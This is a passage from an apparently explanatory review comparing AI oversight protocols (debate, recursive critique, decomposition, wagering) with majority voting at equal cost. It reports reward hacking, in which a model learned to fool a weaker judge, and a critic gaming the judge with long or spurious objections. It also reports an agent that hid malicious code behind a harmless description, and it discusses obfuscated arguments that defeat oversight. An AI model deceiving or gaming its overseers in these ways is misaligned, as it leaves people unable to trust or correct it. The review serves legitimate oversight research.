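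Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, came closer to a fair comparison with voting. Each model made a prediction and placed a bet, and larger bets gave its prediction more weight. Under the payment rule, a model does best by betting in proportion to how much it expects to outperform the others, and betting nothing if it expects to do worse. Of the seven baselines, the closest to a vote was an equally weighted average of the models' predictions. Both methods needed one prediction from each model, so they used about the same computation, apart from what was needed to learn how to bet. Luo and colleagues also report that betting predicted about as well as a central system trained on all the models' internal states.

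| Questions | Equal weights, % correct | Weighted by bets, % correct | Best single model, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedMCQA) | 76.5 | 81.2 | 79.8 |
| General exams (MMLU) | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| Medical research, one of four copies sees the abstract | 71.7 | 87.0 | 87.6 |

In the last row, the best single model is the copy that has the abstract. Betting helped most there because that copy learned to bet heavily and the others learned to bet little. When all the models were given only the question, betting beat equal weights by 2 to 5 points but did about as well as the best model alone.

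These results do not carry over directly to oversight, because the models learned to bet from questions with known answers. A supervisor who cannot check the answers cannot calculate the payments. Hubinger's proposal replaces the known answer with the judge's final opinion, but the judge may be wrong.

Bayesian truth serum is another scheme, designed to reward honesty without knowing the answers. Voters also predict how others will vote, and the scheme favours answers that turn out to be more popular than predicted. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* compared several versions of it with a majority vote among the same four language models on 871 code-review questions. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than the majority vote, although the scheme did make the models' combined confidence more accurate. The paper notes that the theory assumes voters respond strategically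 to rewards, which these models did not, and that the models' training data largely overlapped.

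## Splitting a judgment into parts and criticising the critics

In market making, a judge weighs every argument about a whole question. Decomposition splits the question into smaller ones that the judge can answer. The payroll clerk may not be able to tell whether a program is correct, but could check whether one payslip adds up. Recursive critique keeps the question whole and adds layers of criticism for the judge to read. Both methods produce a lot of intermediate work. The simple alternative is to spend the same effort judging the whole question several times and taking a vote.

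### How decomposition works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method based on decomposition, which they call iterated amplification:

1. A person takes a hard question and writes smaller questions whose answers would help.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
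4. The AI trains to give that final answer directly.
5. The person moves on to harder questions, with the improved AI answering the smaller ones.

At first the AI's answers are random, so it can learn only what the person can work out alone. Once it has learned the easy answers, the person can use them to reach slightly harder ones.

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to the judge's verdict. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of an AI that writes novels. Reading a whole novel to reward or penalise the AI would take too long, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People first train these assistants on tasks that are easier to judge, then use their reports to judge the novel.

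Iterated amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of an AI can do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that the improvement can be small. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the AI can still learn from the result. That improvement is much less attractive to someone who only wants a verdict today, because it takes ten times the compute.

### The size of the tree

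If each question splits into *b* smaller ones, and the splitting happens *d* times, the result is a tree that ends in

*b*<sup>*d*</sup>

small judgments. With three branches and four levels, the clerk has 81 small judgments to make and another 40 to combine them. At the weak judge's price in the earlier worked example, all 121 would cost about 24 cents, three times as much as the debate. A person who spent three minutes on each would need six hours.

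Debate avoids most of this work. In the prime-counting example, the full tree has about a million leaves, but the judge checks only one. This works only if the opponent can find the bad branch.

Errors also add up. If a judge is right about each part with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all *n* parts right is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. A judge who is right 99% of the time gets all 81 small judgments right only 44% of the time. To get all of them right 90% of the time, the judge would need an error rate of about one in 770 per judgment.

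When the parts are separate checks for faults, splitting does harm mostly through false alarms. A program with one fault fails if the check covering that fault catches it, whatever the other 80 checks find, but a sound program has to pass all 81. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 56% of sound programs will fail at least one.

### Training without the whole tree

Christiano and colleagues' method never has to expand the whole tree of subquestions. In one of their tasks, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the AI has to find which item it reaches after applying the rule up to 63 times. It can find the answer for 32 applications by answering two questions about 16. Splitting all the way down would take 32 single steps, but an AI that has already learned the 16-step answers needs only two calls.

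On five tasks of this kind, a system trained with iterated amplification learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to produce its own training answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly at each deeper level, because one answer depended on several others, but the errors did not stop the system from learning.

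The experiments show that the training can work if good splits are available. They provide little evidence about whether people can find such splits for real problems, because a hand-written program did the splitting and every task had a known algorithm.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried decomposition on a more realistic task. Software cut a novel into short passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time in the first part of the book, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. Human reviewers compared alternative summaries at randomly chosen steps, so they didn't have to read the whole book or judge every summary.

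Wu and colleagues estimated that each human judgment of a book summary would have cost more than 50 times as much without decomposition, because someone would have had to read the whole book. The saving is large even if the model has to write hundreds of extra summaries, because the reader's time is the main expense.

The summaries matched human-written ones in quality for only about 5% of books, and they often left out important details or missed the broader context. Giving the model earlier summaries as background helped it follow later passages. Extra training on the shortest passages generally improved the summaries one level up, which suggests that mistakes at the bottom had been spreading to higher levels. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the experiment is better evidence about saving human effort than about the best way to summarise a book.

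### Help from one critic

Before testing critiques of critiques, researchers had to show that critiques help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in short summaries of longer texts. Some also saw eight criticisms written by a model. They found about 50% more flaws than those without help and took hardly any longer, although most of the extra flaws were minor.

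The most informative test used summaries that people had deliberately written with a subtle flaw. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help.

| Criticisms of the misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

People made more criticisms with help, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does, as in the clerk's case.

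Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques helped the model improve its own summaries. In one method, the model wrote several critiques and used the best one to revise the summary. In the other, it revised the summary eight times without critiques and kept the best revision. The second method appeared to do better for the same computation, so the researchers concluded that critiques might not be competitive. This result concerns a model improving its own work. When the critiques are for human readers, writing eight short ones takes little computation relative to the time they save.

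McAleese and colleagues applied the method to computer code two years later. They had a critic model examine answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique and found a serious problem 24% of the time. As a control, a second person reviewed, without a critique, answers that had been rated flawless and found a serious problem 6% of the time. Part of the difference probably comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

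Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more invented ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training. People working with the critic wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but no more complete than the critic's own, so their main contribution was to filter out invented bugs. Each critique also took more compute than its length suggests, because the system generated 28 candidates and selected one.

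### Critiques of critiques at equal effort

Wen and colleagues first tested recursive critique with people in every role. They recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had experience labelling data, and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. In each chain, two people answered a question. Two others each read both answers and gave their own verdict with reasons. A final person read all of this and chose an answer, a step the researchers call a critique of critiques.

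The experiment tested whether people answer better after reading two layers of earlier work. It did not isolate the task of judging a critique, because the final person could see the original question and both answers. Wen and colleagues count the chain as equal in effort to five answers, and compare it with two votes of the same size, one among independent answers and one among first-level critiques. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

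| Questions | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| School maths | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| Average | 64.3 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 80.3 |

The critique of critiques scored 16 percentage points higher than a single answer. Voting alone gained 11.5 of those points, so only the remaining 4.5 can be credited to the critiques. The second level of critique scored 1.6 points higher than a vote among first-level critiques, or about one more correct answer in each set of 64 questions. With 320 questions, the margin of error on an accuracy near 80% is about four points. It is therefore plausible but not certain that critique beats plain voting,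 and there is little sign that the second level added anything.

The comparison was fair in its use of time, since a full chain took about 78 minutes of human work and five separate answers took 84, based on the average times the researchers recorded. One first-level critique was more efficient. It took as much work as three answers and was right 75.7% of the time on average, about the same as the vote among five answers.

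A third level did better, though Wen and colleagues tried it on only two sets of questions. It scored 67.2% on English reading, against 63.3% for the best vote with the same effort, and 93.8% on maths, against 91.2%. Each lead amounts to only two or three questions. A third-level verdict on an English question took almost two hours of work in total, or about $78 at the wage assumed earlier.

### People judging AI critiques

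All the participants in that experiment had similar abilities, so it did not test supervision of a stronger system. Wen and colleagues then chose harder maths and English questions on which two Qwen2.5 models did better than the participants. The models wrote the answers and all the critiques, and a person gave the final verdict.

| AI and questions | Person alone | AI's answer | Person reads AI answers | Person also reads critiques | Person also reads critiques of critiques |
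|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, maths | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| 72B model, maths | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| 7B model, English | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| 72B model, English | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Average | 39.1 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 64.5 | 64.1 |

People who read two AI answers were more accurate than the AI that wrote them. Reading critiques as well raised their accuracy by 2.4 points on average, but critiques of critiques added nothing. Wen and colleagues write that people consistently beat the AI's output from the level below, but people were slightly less accurate in two of the twelve comparisons.

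This experiment also lacks the control that made the first one informative, a vote among the AI's answers. The table compares people only with individual AI outputs. Several more answers would have cost a few cents, while a person's verdict took 15 to 25 minutes. If a vote had also reached 64%, there would have been no reason to pay a human reader, at least with an honest AI.

### Models criticising models

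When models filled every role, recursive critique mostly failed to improve on their first answers. Wen and colleagues found some gains when they looked only at questions that a model got right less than 70% of the time. On hard maths questions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% after one level of critique, 35.2% after two and 35.9% after three. On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 25.7% to 39.6% after the first critique and was slightly lower at later levels.

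This selection makes critique look better than it would in normal use. It leaves out questions the model usually gets right, where a critic has the most opportunity to do harm. It also disadvantages voting, which does badly when most answers are wrong.

Cases where a critic received one right answer and one wrong one test the theory more directly. If judging becomes easier at each level, the critic should choose the right answer more often at higher levels. Qwen chose it 55.5% of the time at the first level, 55.7% at the second and 52.3% at the third. Gemma 2 9B improved from 42.3% to 51.1%, which is still no better than choosing at random. At the first level, Gemma also gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time when both answers it read were right.

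People may have done better partly because each person in a chain knew different things. Wen and colleagues suggest training models to identify the critical errors and to write more varied critiques. Their models were also small by current standards. Elasky and colleagues later found that one critique from a stronger model gave nearly all the benefit of a debate, so the weak results here probably reflect the limits of those critics more than the limits of critique in general.

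Critique can also replace the counting step in a vote. In *RTLC* (2026), a model gives several verdicts on which of two answers is better. It then reads all the verdicts and their reasons and makes a final choice, so a well-argued minority verdict can win. This final choice differed from the majority vote on 24 questions and was right on 18 of them. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The method needs only one more call than the vote, though that call has a longer input because it includes all the earlier verdicts and reasons.

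### Parallel searches for sabotaged research

Splitting a judgment into parts may help most when the judge does not know where to look. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI judges can tell honest AI safety research from research that someone has subtly sabotaged. They used Auditing Sabotage Bench, on which people also do poorly. The judge examines the code behind a piece of research and decides whether the research is genuine.

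They found little or no benefit from debate compared with a lone judge. They then tried a strategy loosely inspired by earlier work, including the Extract-and-Evaluate method. Many agents worked in parallel, each investigating one specific way the research might have been sabotaged.

This raised AUROC by about 0.09. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged project gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An increase from 0.70 to 0.79, for example, would mean that the judge ranked nine more of every hundred such pairs correctly.

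Yudelson and colleagues say the gain is within noise. If a test had nine sabotaged projects and nine honest ones, for example, a judge's AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.12, which is larger than the reported gain. The result is a reason to run a bigger experiment, but not a good enough reason for a supervisor to choose the parallel method.

Even if a swarm of agents reliably beat a lone judge, the gain might come from doing more work rather than from dividing it. One control could use the same number of agents, have each audit the whole project, and average their suspicion scores. If that did as well as the swarm, there would be no need to divide the work. Another control would let a single investigator work for longer.

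The philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of agent swarms suggests that the single investigator could be a strong competitor. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance, though they could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents improved performance only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Those swarms were not searching for sabotage, and separate investigations may duplicate less work. But unless speed matters, splitting a search among agents has to make up for this inefficiency.

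### When splitting beats repetition

Suppose a weak judge gets a hard yes-or-no question right only 40% of the time, but the question splits into ten parts and the judge is right about each part 95% of the time. The judge then gets all ten parts right 60% of the time, which rises to 93% if it gives three independent verdicts on each part and takes the majority. That uses 30 short verdicts. Taking the majority of 30 verdicts on the whole question would do worse than a single verdict, because voting helps only when the judge is usually right.

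If the judge usually gets the whole question right and its mistakes vary, voting is the simpler choice. Wen and colleagues' experiments with people were close to this case, which is why a plain vote achieved almost three-quarters of the gain.

Splitting can also expose a mistake that the judge makes every time, such as overlooking Sunday night shifts. The judge might find the fault at once if asked specifically what happens to a shift that crosses midnight on Sunday. But if neither the clerk nor the AI that divides the work thinks to ask about night shifts, assigning more agents to the listed parts will not help.

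Some faults are also mismatches between parts. One part of the program might end the week at midnight on Sunday while another ends it on Monday morning. Each could pass its own check, and the payslips would still be wrong. A reviewer who looks at the whole program might notice the conflict. The clerk could add a check that the parts agree, but with 81 parts there are 3,240 pairs to compare.

Other judgments may not divide into a manageable number of parts. *Debate update*, a report on debate research, concludes that people may be able to verify an argument piece by piece only if it is small relative to the computation used in training. It argues that many important decisions rest on arguments too large or too fragile to check this way. For those decisions, people would have to rely partly on what a model has learned from its training data, as they do when they accept its judgment without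 splitting it into parts.

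## Whether simple methods hold up when a model is dishonest

In most of the experiments so far, a cheap method did about as well as an elaborate protocol. But the models in those experiments were usually trying to answer correctly, or were arguing for a wrong answer because someone had told them to. Supporters of complex protocols think such tests leave out the situation that the protocols are for. Their argument runs as follows:

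1. Present models mostly try to give the right answer, so a supervisor who trusts them, or takes a vote among their answers, does well in tests.
2. A future model might have a constant reason to give a false answer, either because training rewarded it for winning approval or because it has aims of its own.
3. Such a model would give the same false answer every time, so a vote would not help. A stronger judge from the same family might make the same mistake.
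4. A protocol that rewards another model for exposing false answers could still work.

If a developer rewarded the payroll AI whenever a clerk approved its program, the AI would learn to write programs that produce tidy payslips, because clerks approve those, and would never learn to handle Sunday nights. Eleven copies of it would approve the faulty program. Rewarding a critic whenever the clerk rejects a program would encourage it to look for the fault.

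### Are present models honest?

The first premise seems roughly right for ordinary questions. Hubinger, who proposed market making, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but is very worried about future ones. That opinion fits the experiments in which models that could choose their own side usually chose the right one. Models seem less reliably honest on long tasks. For example, one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 gave its malicious code a harmless-looking description.

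Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, argued in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that models' good behaviour so far is weak evidence of how more capable models will behave. Developers have mostly trained models on tasks that people still did better, so people could supervise them. Irving gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind model that learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

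The interviewer objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that a more capable one would apply the lesson to poetry too. Irving agreed that models may generalise better as they improve, but thought people were relying on this too much.

### A model trained to win approval

The second premise has experimental support. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. Its reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is like RLHF but with an AI in place of human raters. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

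The model's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The model had learned to write solutions that the judge accepted even when they were wrong, which is a form of reward hacking.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on every solution, and the reward was the share that were favourable. The method was therefore already close to a majority vote, but the model still learned to fool the judge. Repeating the verdict does not remove errors that the judge makes every time, and training can exploit those errors.

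Irving compares this to the board game Go. A program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns moves that work against that opponent but loses badly to a strong one.

It is less certain whether models will develop aims of their own. The interviewer described an argument by Rohin Shah, one of the researchers on the mathematics experiment, that developers will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or at most a month. On this argument, models would not learn to attempt to take over the world, because that would take longer. Irving replied that a plan lasting several years can consist of tasks that each take less than a week. A model trained for approval can also give false answers consistently, so the case for complex protocols does not depend on who is right.

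### Models that make the same mistakes

A supervisor could poll models from different developers or ask a stronger model instead of taking a vote among copies of one model, but both alternatives work less well if the models make the same errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data made little difference. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula that Begin and colleagues applied to betting agents, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.2 provide about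 as much as 2.1.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by the same amount, though neither made a mistake. The same applies to people, but the human figures come from other research, so the true difference between people and models could be smaller or larger.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. With four options, two models that picked among the three wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, although this may be partly because better models tend to choose wrong answers that are nearly right.

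A more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it still makes are more likely to match those of the capable model it is checking, which weakens the case for a stronger judge.

However, these studies measured ordinary mistakes, and lies may follow a different pattern. If one developer's training rewards a particular falsehood, another developer's model may not repeat it. A vote among models from several developers probably protects better against one model's dishonesty than against misconceptions they all learned from similar data. It also costs about the same as a vote among copies of one model, if the models' prices are similar.

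Debate can also suffer from shared errors when the critic is a copy of the model it criticises. But if that model has detected the Sunday-night fault and is concealing it, the critic has probably detected it too. Debate rewards the critic for winning, which gives it an incentive to reveal the fault, while voting gives the copies no such incentive.

### Training against an opponent

Most of the debate experiments in earlier sections used debaters that had not been trained to win. An early attempt to train debaters in 2023 did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues reported the first success in 2024, with debates about stories that the judge could not read.

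They began with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and trained it to imitate transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4. The model then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side of a debate. For each speech, the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate served as the reward, *r*. Training pushed the model to prefer the first speech over the second with probability

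σ(γ*r*<sub>1</sub> − γ*r*<sub>2</sub>),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ controls how much a difference in reward matters. Two equally persuasive speeches get a target of 50%, and a large difference moves the target close to 0% or 100%. This stage did not use the correct answers to the questions.

This training made judges four percentage points more accurate, while training consultants did not improve accuracy. But double consultancy, the strongest baseline, closed most of the gap between debate and a single assigned consultant. In the same group's preliminary experiments with one speech per side, more skilful models made judges more accurate in the consultancy baselines too, so debate's advantage may depend on the set-up. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, was a stronger model than the debaters, whose only advantage over it was that they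 could read the story.

The 2026 mathematics experiment is a better test of supervision by a weaker judge, because nothing was hidden and the model soon became better at mathematics than its judge. Kenton and colleagues compared the plain judge with a version of debate in which the same model also trained as a critic. The critic read each solution and wrote a critique, and the judge read both. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

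| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new questions, % |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6 |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 77.3 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the plain judge and a reward based on the correct answers. The judge model solved 66.7% of the questions when it attempted them itself.

The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than what happened after accuracy peaked. Accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps with debate but declined with the plain judge. Without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy has peaked and may train for too long. A developer who can check even a small sample of answers could stop in time and would lose only about two points by using the plain judge.

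Debate was also slower to train. Only half of each batch trained the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. Slower training could delay reward hacking, so the critic may not be the only reason accuracy stayed high.

With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner, but letting the solver rebut the critique offset this. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training than in checking finished answers, where Elasky and colleagues found that they added almost nothing.

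In another test, which came closer to the second premise, the researchers prompted the model to behave in a misaligned way. Training improved its accuracy despite the prompt under both methods, though debate reached a higher peak. With a weaker judge, the plain method led to reward hacking very quickly and debate did not. This is encouraging, but training can probably override an instruction in a prompt more easily than a habit from earlier training.

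### When the critic misleads the judge

The critic is rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution is wrong, whether or not it is. In early runs of the mathematics experiment, the critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic won almost every time. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that, without a restriction like this, debate training will probably teach the models to exploit the judge.

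They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. They attribute the difference partly to the easier questions in that experiment, which left the model little to learn. In another 2026 study, Gould and colleagues imitated training by choosing the best of several attempts. Critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. An ordinary untrained critic might therefore provide much of the benefit at a lower cost.

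Even a critic rewarded for accuracy can be slow to learn to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to help train a critic, but it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy and hard to change.

### A vote over random evidence

A remake of the 2018 pixel experiment shows that a simple method can also be robust. The judge was a small image classifier that could see only four of an image's 36 squares. A consultant proposed a label for the image and revealed the squares that made the judge most confident in that label.

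The consultant's answer was right less often when it searched harder for persuasive squares, with accuracy falling by 3% to 23% across six sets of images. In debate, where an opponent chose half of the squares, accuracy stayed about the same. But debate was at most 2.9% better than a consultant that did not search for persuasive squares. Using such a consultant is roughly equivalent to pooling the judge's opinions over many random selections of squares.

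That simple method was robust because nobody with a stake in the verdict had chosen the evidence. The payroll clerk could do something similar by checking weeks picked at random instead of those the AI suggests. Random checks would still miss a rare fault, such as one that affects a single night shift a year, but an opponent that knew about the fault could point it out.

Training the judge was another good alternative. Once the judge had learned from squares the AIs selected, debate was only about as effective as consultancy. A real supervisor would need to know the right answers to train a judge this way, and a human judge would be harder to retrain than an image classifier.

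### As the gap widens

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well a weaker system can oversee a stronger one in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. They measured the ability gap with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger gap means the stronger player should win more often. Elasky and colleagues report that, for a given gap, debate had the highest success rate when oversight passed through a chain of systems. In all four games, success became less likely as the supervised system grew stronger.

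The games involve different tasks, so the results do not show that debate would do best if all four approaches faced the same problem. They also do not show whether debate would beat a majority vote. But the decline in every game is a reason not to assume that a protocol that works with today's models will work with much stronger ones.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The prime-counting debate described at the start works because Bob always knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. Suppose instead that Alice defends the payroll program with a 100-step argument in which one step is false, but neither AI can tell which. Bob can say the conclusion looks wrong, but Alice can reply that he should be able to name the mistake. If he picks a step at random, there is a 99% chance that the clerk will check it, find it sound and believe Alice.

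In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a debater can win with a complicated false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate. The problem appeared when Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, ran debates between people about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Her team fixed several other weaknesses in the debate rules but, according to Irving's account to 80,000 Hours, got stuck on this one.

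Irving expects the problem to affect other methods, including iterated amplification, once AI systems work on questions that people cannot check. A majority vote would not obviously help, because voters who cannot find the false step may all accept the argument.

The lack of obfuscated arguments in recent results is weak evidence that debate is safe from them. Irving says that models become less accurate after only a couple of rounds of argument, whereas people can debate for hours. In an online comment, Irving adds that experiments since the original work have been too underpowered to detect the problem.

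### What prover-estimator debate proves

Theorists have tried to change the rules so that an honest debater does not need to find the hidden flaw. A first step, in 2023, was doubly-efficient debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, and a dishonest opponent gains no advantage even from exponentially more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then addressed obfuscated arguments in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, which works roughly as follows:

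1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice may challenge an estimate as too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on one of the smaller claims, until it reaches something the judge can check.

In the example, Bob could now give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true instead of having to name the false one. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, it has only a 37% chance of being true (0.99<sup>100</sup>). Alice cannot tell which step is false either, so she has no good way to show that a particular estimate is wrong.

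An honest Alice could face the same problem, because a true conclusion that depends on 100 steps also looks unlikely if Bob is slightly unsure about each one. The proof therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps do not change the conclusion much. Independent evidence can provide this stability. For example, three independent arguments, each with a 37% chance of being sound and each enough to establish the conclusion, would together raise its probability to about 75%.

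Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under this kind of assumption, an honest player can win using about as much computation as its opponent. Irving also lists "A-provability" as a requirement, meaning that Alice knows how to answer the claims correctly. Without this requirement, a mathematician could rewrite almost any problem so that plenty of independent evidence existed in principle, even if Alice could not produce it.

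No one knows whether important real questions meet these conditions. A safety argument about a complex program might depend on every one of its steps, in which case the protocol would not guarantee that the honest side wins.

The proof also applies only to players that use good strategies for the game. A model merely prompted to play Alice may argue badly, and one prompted to play Bob may give careless probabilities. Results from such models would neither refute the theorem nor confirm that its assumptions hold.

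Training does not necessarily produce the right strategies either, as Guan and Hou found in a related game. Elasky and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Buhl and colleagues to use debate training in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The proposal requires debate to provide a trustworthy reward. It also assumes that the models try enough alternatives to find the intended strategies (exploration) and that training settles on those strategies (convergence), and it makes further assumptions about obfuscated arguments.

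### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to build superhuman AI, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky began by suggesting that they disagreed about how hard alignment is. He expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superhuman AI. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

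But Irving does not think existing protocols are good enough. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that scalable oversight would work for superhuman AI, and that none of the methods now in use definitely works at that scale. His new research organisation, Resolution, aims to use theory and small experiments to find out which methods fail and why, and to persuade AI companies to adopt better ones.

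If Yudkowsky is right about how hard the problem is, replacing a vote with a debate would not make superhuman AI safe, and good results with weaker models could make developers overconfident. Irving thinks the problem may be solvable, and if he is right, a protocol that looks too expensive today could still be worth developing for more capable systems. He expects that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He suggests that companies might be able to use a method that is two to ten times slower during a temporary pause in AI development, but he thinks this would be hard while they are racing each other.

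## How to design a fair comparison

Few of the experiments so far have compared a protocol with all of its obvious alternatives at the same cost. For example, Elasky and colleagues did not test a majority vote among the judge's own verdicts, and most studies of voting had no judge. A team that wants a fairer comparison has to make several decisions before it runs any model.

### Purpose and budget

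A team comparing oversight protocols has to state whether it wants better verdicts now or a better reward for training. For verdicts, it should measure accuracy, or the money lost through errors, at a given cost per case. For training, it should measure how much more reward an AI gets by telling the truth, and count the protocol's cost as a training expense.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that researchers testing whether an idea works should measure compute, which does not change when a company cuts its prices, while developers choosing a product should measure dollars. Costs also have to reflect how people will use the system. One benchmark has a model read a novel once and answer all the questions about it together, although people usually ask one at a time. Kapoor and colleagues found that looking up relevant passages was about as accurate as reading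 the whole novel. It cost half as much under the benchmark's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when the model had to reread the novel for each question.

The strength of the baseline can depend on which unit of spending is matched. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, compared majority voting with a system that rewrites an answer as a series of steps and has AI judges check each one. The system used as many output tokens as about 8 ordinary answers, but as many total tokens as about 19. At the strong model's prices in the earlier worked example, it would cost as much as about 11 answers. The team should match on whatever is scarce, which for a human judge is usually reading time.

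A fair comparison should also match methods on the tokens they use rather than the maximum they are allowed. Hu and colleagues gave voting and debate the same limit of 960 output tokens per question. On questions that required combining several facts, voting typically used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, and debate used between 422 and 518. Voting could have generated several times as many answers without using more tokens than debate.

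*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends counting failed calls, discarded attempts and timeouts that incur a charge. These can make up much of the cost. In a diagnostic run by Gupta and colleagues, 52 of the 88 problems that finished without a technical error never reached a judge because the system had not written the steps in a valid form. The system recorded them as cases it had declined to answer, as if a judge had found fault with the reasoning.

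An elaborate protocol can beat a simple one even when their budgets match. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a system in which several AI verifiers check and repair artificial websites for training web agents. A version limited to about the same number of tokens as a single verifier raised the share of feasible tasks from 70.4% to 87.4%. Since token use was nearly equal, the gain must have come mainly from how the verifiers divided and ordered the work.

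### Equal information and equal tuning

Every judge should see the same material, or the baseline will be too weak for a fair comparison. A judge working alone should also have the same tools as a critic. If only the critic can run a program, a gain may come from running the program rather than from the criticism.

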